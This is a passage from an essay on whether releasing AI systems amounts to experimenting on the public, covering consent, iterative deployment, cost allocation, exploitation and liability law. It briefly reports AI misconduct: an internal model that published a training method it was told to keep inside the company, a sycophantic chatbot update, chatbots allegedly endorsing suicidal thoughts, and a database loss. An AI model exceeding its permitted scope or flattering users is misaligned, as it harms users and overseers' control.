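| Doing good, with clear responsibility | Have reason to expect social benefits; decide who sets up, monitors and stops the experiment | Three companies' systems played a part in the loss of PocketOS's database |
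| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw | A pedestrian cannot withdraw from a driverless-car trial |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; distribute hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Teenagers confide in chatbots designed for adults |

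Van de Poel deliberately leaves individual consent off the list. He thinks informed consent, which some earlier writers on engineering ethics made the main requirement, fails for many technologies. It is often impossible to identify everyone a technology might affect. Even if it were possible, requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. And nobody can explain risks that are still unknown. He therefore replaces individual consent with public information, collective approval and a right to withdraw. A majority might approve a risk that falls on a few people, so he relies on the conditions under justice to protect that minority.

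The conditions leave a lot to judgement. Van de Poel describes them as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. A company that released a model to 1% of its users for a week and waited for complaints would satisfy the wording of the condition on gradual scaling, but it might not learn what gradual scaling is meant to reveal.

Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, take a different approach and treat the choice of a test as a trade-off. The value of a test *a* is

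u(a) = E[information gained] − Σ wⱼ E[harm of type j] − E[cost],

where E means the expected amount and each weight wⱼ says how much a type of harm, such as a loss of privacy, matters. The team should choose the test with the highest value. By this reasoning, a live test that carries some risk may be justified if it prevents much more harm after release. The researchers give Tesla's tests of automated driving on California roads, which critics blamed for several crashes, as an example of harm done by a test itself.

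The company gains the information and pays the cost, while the harm falls mostly on other people, so a team that considers only its own interests will set the formula's weights on harm too low. Adding up the harm also hides who suffers it. A test expected to harm 100 users scattered across the population gets the same score as one expected to harm 100 teenagers.

Testing on too few kinds of people can be unfair as well. Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 AI medical devices approved by US regulators, 54 of them high-risk. Of the 130, 93 had not been evaluated at more than one site. Patients at other hospitals may be the first to find out whether such a device works for people like them.

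### What accepting the terms of service achieves

Companies that do claim consent usually point to the terms of service. This counts as consent in the Belmont Report's sense only if people read and understand the terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 university students to join a social network that the students did not know was fake. Its terms included handing over a first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. They spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken about 16 minutes to read. Students who expect no harm from a new website may be especially careless, but there is little reason to think people read a chatbot's terms much more closely.

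Even users who read the terms of use carefully might not learn much about an experiment. Schaer's team ran one on SOFISwiki, a database of more than 50,000 social-science research projects, to find out what encourages people to contribute. Beforehand, the researchers added a paragraph on online experiments to the terms of use and showed a pop-up about the changes. The terms said that experiments might happen but did not give every detail. The researchers then randomly assigned users to groups that saw different information about their projects after logging in. The support desk noticed no significant rise in questions, which could mean that users were content or that they did not know what was happening.

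Notices about a particular change can fail to reach users too. Anthropic says it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 and announced the change inside the product. A blogger who uses the program daily writes in Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* that nobody announced it. Both could be sincere, since the blogger may have missed the notice.

Consent also requires a real chance to refuse. SOFISwiki's users could avoid the experiment only by giving up the database. People whose work depends on an AI product may find it much harder to leave. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to workplaces, where an employee may have no say in which tools the employer buys.

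People can't refuse a test they don't know about, but telling them what a test is for may change how they behave and spoil the result. Schaer raises this problem but doesn't solve it. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information if doing so is necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. A company could follow a similar rule by offering one setting that excludes a user from all experiments and by later publishing what it tested. The results would then represent only the people who stayed in, which is a fairly small drawback if few people leave. The setting would not protect users from an update released to everyone.

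Some tests would be hard to justify even under that rule. In another of Schaer's projects, his team supplied an online toy shop with an experimental search ranking. They knew it had faults but submitted it anyway to see whether it had any effect. They mixed its results with the shop's usual ones, so shoppers were less likely to get a bad list. The worst outcome was presumably a frustrating search for a toy, but a developer that did the same with medical answers could injure someone.

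The Common Rule normally requires a parent's permission and the child's own agreement for research on children. Kramer and his colleagues selected people who viewed Facebook in English, and Facebook accepted members from the age of 13, so their sample probably included children whose parents knew nothing about the study. Companies can ask for a parent's permission when someone opens an account, but a child can tick the box. A parent who does let their child use a chatbot has not agreed to each new version of it.

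### Bystanders and driverless cars

A passenger chooses to get into a driverless car, but other people on the road, such as a cyclist in the next lane, have not accepted any terms. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, which worries van de Poel, so any consent has to be collective.

California provides something like it through state permits for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026 the state barred cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from its freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

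The same article gives Waymo's own estimate that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Nobody asks cyclists to consent to sharing the road with human drivers, including learners. If Waymo's comparison is fair, it would be odd to give cyclists a veto over a car that is much less likely to injure them.

This is a strong argument for allowing the cars in general, though it depends on Waymo's choice of comparison and is weaker for freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads. An average over those miles is weak evidence of how a car behaves at a closed freeway lane, where a mistake at high speed could be much worse. In van de Poel's terms, the same car can be well tested on one road and experimental on another.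 California's decision treated freeways differently from other roads, without waiting for an injury.

Driverless cars meet some of the conditions better than chatbots do, because a public authority approves them, collects crash reports and can stop part of the service. Chatbots don't need approval from any American authority before release, though their answers can also harm people who never use them.

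### The charge that AI companies test on the public

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told an audience in Berlin on 6 November 2026 that "we are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" run by about a dozen people, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. He complained that aviation, construction and drug companies must prove to independent assessors that their products are safe, while AI companies do much of the assessment themselves.

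Three days later, Barnes (2026) made a similar charge in The New Republic, in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. He relied partly on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, in which the company says that the effects of its technology are not yet fully understood and that some capabilities may become apparent only after release. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also says in the filing that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

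Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. The filing is therefore weak evidence that any particular release was reckless, and it does not show that Anthropic set out to use its customers as test subjects. It does support the charge of experimenting on people in van de Poel's sense, because Anthropic accepts that it cannot know all the effects of a model beforehand.

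AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it. In *'We would have been better off never developing it'* (Tom's Guide), he compares current practice with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects and showed the danger of releasing products first and suing later. Drug companies gather such evidence from trials on volunteers, so his proposal would still involve experiments on people, but the early ones would be smaller and subject to outside review. Rare failures would still reach the public, as rare side effects do after a drug is approved.

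The companies have defended their general approach, though not in direct reply to these critics. OpenAI's *Our Approach to AI Safety* (2023) argues that no amount of laboratory testing can predict all the ways people will use or abuse the company's technology, so learning from real use is essential to making it safer. This is largely true, but it doesn't explain why the company alone should decide when a model is ready for public use.

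Anthropic has admitted that its tests have limits. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes a research post in which the company writes that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and that "good ones are hard to build". The company recommends testing longer conversations and checking automatic graders against human experts. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay allows more time for safety work without giving the public a say in the release.

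Bengio's complaint about self-assessment is harder to answer. Developers let outside groups test their models, but Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what those groups can publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). An ethics committee can keep a company's secrets and still protect people, because it can stop a study. An outside evaluator usually can't stop a release, so if it also can't publish its findings, it has little means of protecting the people who will use the model.

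## Arguments over leaving discovery to users

If nobody outside a company can stop a release, the company decides when the public starts to find its product's faults. OpenAI defends this practice as "iterative deployment", releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that this helps the company learn about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit from AI. Critics answer that the developer should bear the cost of finding faults because it can find them more cheaply than its users can and it profits from the release.

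### The case for releasing and learning

The case has four premises. OpenAI's statements support the first three. The fourth, that users can leave, is implicit. The case needs it because continued use is weak evidence that people accept a risk if they cannot leave.

1. Some failures appear only in real use.

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. About two years later, its *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. After its staff tried out a long-running model in 2026, OpenAI concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

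Although tests miss some failures, a developer may still have tested too little. Anthropic could have measured the damage from Claude Code's word limits before release, since a broader set of evaluations revealed it afterwards. Developers can also learn from real use without opening a model to the public. A small group inside OpenAI found the long-running model's failures while the company was watching and could cut off access.

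OpenAI could reply that its staff are a poor sample of the public. Engineers who give a model research problems are unlikely to discover how it responds to a lonely teenager. This supports some public exposure, but only to find failures that better tests and smaller trials cannot find.

2. Finding failures early, while the stakes are low, reduces total harm.

OpenAI once expected highly capable AI to arrive suddenly and treated its early systems with extra caution as practice for that moment. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

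Suppose an early release harms E people. A later, more widely used version would harm L people if nobody had learned from the early one, and the lesson prevents a share s of that later harm. The early release reduces the total only if

s × L > E.

If the early release harms 100 people and the later one would harm 5,000, releasing early reduces total harm only if the lesson prevents more than 2% of the later harm. This low threshold helps explain the argument's appeal. But this calculation treats all harms as equal, and the lesson benefits people other than the 100 harmed first.

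The premise is much weaker when harm cannot be undone, as with a death, than when a user loses an afternoon. Leaked information is also hard to take back. During OpenAI's internal trial, the long-running model published a new training method that it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That leak did little damage, but a leaked medical record would be just as hard to take back.

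Developers also have to remember what they learn. Anthropic was slow to act on accurate complaints in 2025 and in 2026. OpenAI accepts that what it learns from earlier models is useful but not definitive for later ones. The stakes may also no longer be low. In August 2026 OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

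One argument for leaving discovery to users is that developers can turn a failure into a permanent test. OpenAI reports that improving on the tests it built after its internal trial led to safer behaviour in later use. But developers can learn in steps without releasing a model quickly. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it was concerned about malicious use, and now presents that decision as a product of its older outlook. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees. He says the company released GPT-2 gradually, shared what it learned at each stage and was not too cautious, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*.

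3. Users gain from the product.

A person who gets useful help from a chatbot every day may reasonably put up with an occasional wrong answer. This does not apply to people whom a system harms without serving, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's faulty hiring filter.

Defenders can reply that third parties often gain indirectly, as cyclists would if driverless cars hit fewer of them than human drivers do. They can also argue that the total gains exceed the losses, which economists treat as a question of efficiency. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, call an arrangement efficient if no change would let the winners compensate the losers and still be better off. But winners who could compensate the losers don't always do so, and the time that thousands of employers save doesn't help the rejected applicant unless somebody pays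 her.

4. Users can stop using it.

Customers who stop using a product protect themselves and put pressure on the company, as Cursor's customers did when they cancelled over a policy that didn't exist. But a failure drives people away only if they notice and dislike it, and the first users of ChatGPT's sycophantic update seemed to like it. Employees who use a product for work may not be free to stop.

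Developers could make leaving easier by announcing changes and keeping the previous version available for a while. This would help existing customers, but not people who never chose the product.

The four premises make a good case for releasing a well-tested system to a limited group while the developer watches for failures, but not for releasing it to everyone and waiting for complaints.

### The case for making developers pay

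The opposing case has two premises, one about efficiency and one mainly about fairness.

1. Developers can prevent or find failures more cheaply than users can.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea behind this premise in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort law, which covers when people must pay for harm they cause. Calabresi aims to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

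Calabresi and Melamed argue that if nobody is sure whether an activity's benefits are worth its costs, the costs should fall on the party best placed to compare the two. For accidents and pollution, this suggests the party that can avoid the costs most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". If it's unclear who that is, the costs should go to whoever can most easily induce the cheapest avoider to act, for example by paying it.

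Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, turn the idea into a test for courts. A judge would decide only which party was best placed to calculate whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on the result, without having to do the calculation. That party would then bear the cost of the accident, which would give it a reason to calculate correctly.

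One of their examples shows how putting the cost on the wrong party wastes money. An accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. If the law denies compensation to victims who could have protected themselves at a reasonable price, the injurer may do nothing and rely on the victim to act. The victim then spends $50, which is $45 more than necessary. A developer creates the same waste if it skips a cheap test because customers will check the output.

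Calabresi and Hirschoff also point out that one precaution can prevent many accidents. A $100 safety device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. A single repair to a model can protect everyone who uses it, which makes developers strong candidates for the cheapest avoider. For example, if a $50,000 test spared 10,000 people an error, it would cost $5 a person. Many of them would spend more than $5 worth of time checking the model's answers by hand.

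If a failure is so rare that a developer would need 300,000 test conversations to find it, and so mild that it wastes only a minute, waiting for a user to report it may cost less than testing for it. Some failures also do harm only because of how people use the product. A lawyer can easily check a citation before filing a motion, but the developer can't know which answers will end up in court. If developers had to pay for the harm from every careless use, users would have less reason to be careful. Calabresi and Hirschoff stress that even strict liability, which makes a party pay even if it wasn't careless, has never made anyone a general insurer of their victims. Still, a developer that knows most people ignore its warnings can't treat them as an adequate precaution.

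The party that knows most about a failure may not be the one that can prevent the harm. A developer can test a hiring filter on thousands of prepared applications, but the employer decides whether anyone reviews the rejections. Calabresi and Hirschoff say that a decision in such cases has to weigh each party's advantages.

Open models are the hardest case because there may be no operator monitoring them and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. After release, the cheapest avoider is often the company that builds a product on the model or the individual who runs it at home. Before release, only the developer can make a repair that reaches every copy. OpenAI says that decisions to share weights should account for how a malicious person could modify the model. The cheapest-avoider argument is therefore a strong reason to test an open model before release, but a weaker reason to charge its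 developer for everything that happens afterwards.

2. Developers profit from release.

If a company keeps the gains from a risky activity, it seems unfair to leave the losses with strangers. The company can also spread those losses across its customers through its prices, so that no one person is ruined. But profit alone doesn't determine who should pay. Users of a free service also gain from it, and a developer may earn nothing from a model it gives away. Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice separately from efficiency, so the party who can avoid the losses most cheaply may not be the one who ought in fairness to pay.

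Another argument for making careful companies pay for harm is efficiency. Shavell (2024) explains that people who pay only for harm caused by carelessness have too little reason to limit how much of a dangerous activity they do. A developer could test every release properly and still release too many systems, because the remaining harm would fall on others. The argument applies mainly to activities that stay dangerous even when people take proper care, so it matters more for an agent with access to bank accounts than for a spelling checker.

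The strongest reply to both premises is that delay also harms people, so anyone who argues for more testing has to count that harm. If Waymo's estimate is right, keeping its cars off a suitable road allows some injuries that they would have prevented. Making a company pay for harm does not prohibit a release, but it could still delay one for too long. A cyclist who avoids an accident pays the company nothing, so the company would earn only part of the benefit its cars provide while paying for all the harm they do.

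### One flaw, four people

Suppose a language model sometimes invents a fact about a person when it processes a lot of text. Four people encounter this flaw in different products.

- A paid volunteer tester is looking for errors of this kind. The model gives her a middle name she doesn't have, and she reports it.
- A man asks a free chatbot to tidy up his notes for a doctor. It adds an allergy, and he doesn't notice. He has no idea that the company relies on users to find such errors.
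- A woman applies for a job. The employer's screening software summarises her long CV and adds a dismissal, and the employer rejects her without giving a reason.
- A 13-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot every evening. It tells her that she once said her best friend had insulted her. She never said this, but she believes it and stops speaking to the friend.

| Premise | Paid tester | Free user | Job applicant | Child |
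|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure appears only in real use | No, she finds it in a test | Doubtful, since prepared notes could reveal it | No, prepared CVs could reveal it | Partly, since months of private talk are hard to imitate |
| Finding it early reduces total harm | Yes | Only if someone notices | Only if someone checks the summaries | Only if someone notices, and her loss may be permanent |
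| The person gains from the product | She gains from the pay | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| The person can stop using it | Yes | Yes, but he sees no reason to | No | Yes, but it may be hard for her |
| The developer can avoid the harm more cheaply | Yes, though there is little harm to avoid | Probably, though he could reread his notes | Yes, or the employer can | Yes |
| The developer profits | Yes, from her findings | Perhaps, through advertising or later subscriptions | Yes, the employer pays | Usually |

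Calabresi and Melamed also distinguish three ways the law can protect a person's entitlement, which helps explain why these cases differ. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the entitlement must first agree a price with its holder. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without agreement, but must pay an amount set by a public body such as a court. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it in some or all circumstances.

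A property rule protects the tester, because she agreed in advance to look for failures at a set rate of pay. If the pay is fair and the tests are safe, neither side of the debate has much reason to object.

The free user did not agree to a price, but he benefits from the chatbot and could have reread his notes before the appointment, so he and the developer each have a reasonable case. The developer's case for paying nothing would be weaker if the false allergy led a doctor to avoid the best drug. The developer is also better placed than he is to discover that the chatbot is adding allergies to many people's notes.

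Nearly all the assumptions behind releasing software and learning from its use are false for the job applicant. She gains nothing from the software and cannot opt out of it, and simply comparing the summaries with the CVs would have exposed the error. A liability rule would help her in principle, but she can't claim compensation for a mistake she doesn't know about.

There is a case for making the child's protection from harm inalienable. Calabresi and Melamed write that the law may stop people from selling even their own house, for example if they are incompetent. A 13-year-old is likewise in no position to trade away her protection, however much she enjoys the chatbot. In 2023 OpenAI required users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's approval. In this example, though, her parents would not see the conversation, and fixing the model would not restore the friendship.

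### Unpaid finders and exploitation

Someone who uses a free chatbot may be better off than they would be without it, even after it makes a mistake, and the company gains from their use. Many people who spend an evening documenting a bug also benefit, because the company gets a useful report and uses it to improve the product. Philosophers disagree about whether an arrangement that benefits both sides can still be unfair, and have debated the question in relation to medical research.

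The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. One of its examples is a pharmaceutical firm that tests drugs on poor people in developing countries. Participants in such a trial might receive care they could not otherwise get, but still less than they should.

Whether exploitation makes people worse off depends on what their situation is compared with. For example, if a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, the hiker is better off than without the sale but worse off than if the price were fair. People who find AI failures without pay may be in the same position, since they gain from the repaired product but might gain more if the company paid for their work.

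It is hard to say what a fair share would be. A very unequal division can be free of exploitation, even though equal division seems natural. If the hiker values his life at $1 million, he receives 99.9% of the total gain from the sale, yet nobody would say he is exploiting the seller. Similarly, a user may gain far more from a year of free service than the company gains from one bug report.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer judged fairness instead by the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's ignorance or need. A few real prices are available for comparison, since companies pay bounties for security holes, and DeVos and colleagues paid people $5 for each report of algorithmic bias. If a company pays for one kind of report and takes equally useful reports of another kind for free, by this standard it may owe the unpaid finders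 something. However, people also report faults as a favour, and accepting a favour isn't normally exploitation.

On Benjamin Ferguson's account, A exploits B only if A gains unfairly from B and also believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs B. A company that tests thoroughly and welcomes reports of rare faults would probably not meet the second condition, but one that cuts its testing budget because customers will find the faults for free might well meet it.

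People often defend beneficial but unfair deals with the "non-worseness claim". It holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than leaving them alone if you had a right to leave them alone, you both gain, you both consent, and nobody else suffers. By this reasoning, if a drug company has no duty to run a trial in a poor country, a trial that benefits willing participants can't be worse than no trial. Most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of the claim, including Erik Malmqvist, who has written about it in the context of international clinical research. Someone could also accept the claim and conclude that leaving people alone was worse than it had seemed.

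Even if the claim is true, it applies to few of the disputed arrangements. It covers the paid tester, but the free user's consent is doubtful because he doesn't know the company is relying on him to find its errors, and the child is too young for her consent to count in the usual way. The job applicant doesn't benefit at all, so what happened to her is an ordinary harm. The claim also compares a deal only with no deal, when the company could have offered the same product with better testing.

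Wood (2009), in *Exploitation*, argues that exploitation is not unjust by definition. He thinks a fundamentally just society could be full of it, although he considers it nearly always bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he also warns that banning exploitative deals may leave vulnerable people worse off, and suggests giving them resources so that they no longer need to accept them. For AI, his approach would favour public funding for independent testing over a ban on free chatbots.

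### Positions between the two cases

Several compromises would let developers learn from real use while putting less of the cost on people who never agreed to it.

In opt-in testing, volunteers try a system before everyone else does. Supporters of early release concede that the first people exposed to the risk should be volunteers, and critics concede that some real people will have to be exposed. The main weakness is that volunteers may differ from other users. Gupta and colleagues mention statistical methods to correct for unrepresentative samples, such as giving some participants' results more weight, but these cannot show how a system treats a group that is entirely missing from the test. Opt-in testing also works badly for job applicants, who may fear that refusing will count against them.

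Another compromise limits release according to how severe the possible harm is. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI has said that it may limit some future systems to trusted users, or release only the tools that a system has developed. A developer that accepts such limits concedes that some failures are too dangerous to discover through public use. The compromise also requires critics to accept that milder failures may reach the public. This is a large concession, because the framework deals with severe risks such as help with biological weapons, and none of the harms in the four examples would have stopped a release.

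OpenAI also enforces these limits itself. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. After the company's pause in August 2026, former board member Helen Toner argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her remarks and noted that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time, pointing to market pressure. If a company that tests longer loses customers to one that does not, even well-meaning managers have a reason to leave more failures for users to discover. A rule that applied to every company would reduce this kind of pressure, which some philosophers call structural exploitation.

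A duty to fund monitoring would allow a release but require the developer to look for failures instead of waiting for complaints. This compromise would require developers to accept discovery as a cost of doing business and critics to accept that some people will still encounter a failure before the monitors detect it. Monitoring can be expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs during development, though the company says it won't directly pass this cost on to customers. Monitoring a product in public use could cost more or less. Small developers might not be able to afford a fixed requirement, so legislators could make the duty grow with the number of people exposed.

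In the earlier examples, a monitor could find the false allergy by comparing the man's notes with the chatbot's version, and the false dismissal by comparing the applicant's CV with the summary. The imaginary insult would be harder to detect, because the monitor would have to search months of a child's private conversations to confirm that she had never mentioned one. Her parents might reasonably object to that as well.

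## Who pays once a failure is found

By the time a complaint or a monitor exposes an AI failure, someone has usually lost money, work or health. That person bears the loss unless a law, a contract or a lawsuit shifts it to someone else.

In a small Canadian case, a tribunal shifted the loss from the user to the company that deployed the chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could book first and apply for the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow, and he kept a screenshot. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Although Moffatt had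 good evidence and a defendant that was easy to reach, he waited more than a year for a sum that many people would not have pursued.

### What the terms of service take away

A company's terms of service can limit a claim before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's American consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees a customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also required private arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions. If the cap was enforceable, someone who lost $5,000 by relying on the free version could recover at most $100.

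Courts are often unwilling to enforce such clauses in cases of death or injury, and the EU's new product liability rules do not let a company use a contract to avoid liability under those rules. Some of the people affected, such as pedestrians and job applicants, have not accepted any terms.

Companies can also use their terms of use to argue that the user was at fault. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company replied that his misuse had caused or contributed to the harm, and that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

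### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims for harm use one of two legal routes, and many lawsuits use both.

| | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant owe the claimant a duty of care? | Must prove | Not needed |
| Was the defendant careless? | Must prove | Not needed |
| Is the system legally a product? | Not needed | Must prove |
| Was it defective? | Not needed, though the facts may overlap | Must prove |
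| Did the carelessness or defect cause the harm? | Must prove | Must prove |
| Did the claimant suffer a kind of harm that the law covers? | Must prove | Must prove |

Carelessness is hard for outsiders to prove because the company usually has the best evidence. For example, someone harmed by ChatGPT's sycophantic update would want to show a court that OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, which is public only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

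Strict liability doesn't depend on what the company knew. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. But California's doctrine has traditionally covered tangible products and not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. In Florida, where victims of a 2025 university shooting have sued OpenAI, the company told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Another federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, had ruled in May 2025 that Character.AI's app could be a product, at least where the complaint concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

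A claimant who loses a product liability argument may still win a negligence claim. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

Causation is hard to prove on both routes. OpenAI said in its filing that Raine had told ChatGPT he first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used the chatbot. Evidence that a model gives harmful replies too often does not establish how a particular reply affected a person with other troubles, though the cause of a deleted database is much easier to trace.

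Some lawyers think strict liability is a mistake for AI. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that courts see the harm in the case before them but not the benefits to everyone else, and so may discourage systems that do more good than harm. His argument has some force for driverless cars, because people who avoid injury thanks to one never find out. It is weaker when a developer could have fixed the defect without withdrawing the product.

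### The new European rules

The EU has settled by legislation whether software counts as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software however it is supplied, including over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, which the EU's rules did not expressly cover before.

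The directive also lets a court order the company to hand over relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise (Cutajar, 2026, *Defective By Design*). A developer can't avoid liability by showing that a fault arose after the sale if its own update caused the fault or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety.

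These rules were due to apply from 9 December 2026, but a directive takes effect mainly through national laws. In June 2026, only Hungary had adopted such a law and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On 4 December, Ireland had still not published a draft, though its government had said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

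The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December. Jones Day points out that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the rules. For a chatbot whose model changes every few months, these updates may matter more than the launch date, and lawyers will probably dispute which ones are substantial.

The directive would still not compensate several of the parties in the earlier examples. Only natural persons can claim, so PocketOS, a company, could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, which excludes the rejected job applicant. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, although a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable.

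A "development risks" defence also protects a manufacturer if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence in some circumstances. A developer might invoke it for a failure that appeared only in public use. It should be hard to establish for a failure that was only rare, because a larger test would have found it. It is more plausible for behaviour that nobody yet knew how to test for, and if the defence succeeds, the user who found the failure bears the loss.

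The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the job applicant more, because it would have made fault and causation easier to prove in claims under national law, including discrimination claims. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). The applicant therefore depends on her own country's law. Britain may follow the EU on products. In October 2026 its Law Commission proposed extending strict liability to software and AI, but it does not expect to report until late 2027.

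### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, courts are slowly working out the rules case by case. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 state lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general announced their own suits, which Bernard and Hendrix describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) as coordinated but separately filed.

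Some claimants never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. OpenAI wanted the federal case dismissed as a duplicate, but the judge let it continue in April 2026 because the two deaths raise different questions about causation, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

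A lawsuit can also uncover facts that a third party could not get any other way. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account locked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.

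Settlements stop this process. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed in principle to settle five suits by families whose children had died or been harmed. One was from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the terms were not public. A settlement pays a grieving family sooner and more surely than a trial. But the next family gets no ruling to rely on, and engineers elsewhere learn little about what went wrong.

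### When the company runs out of money

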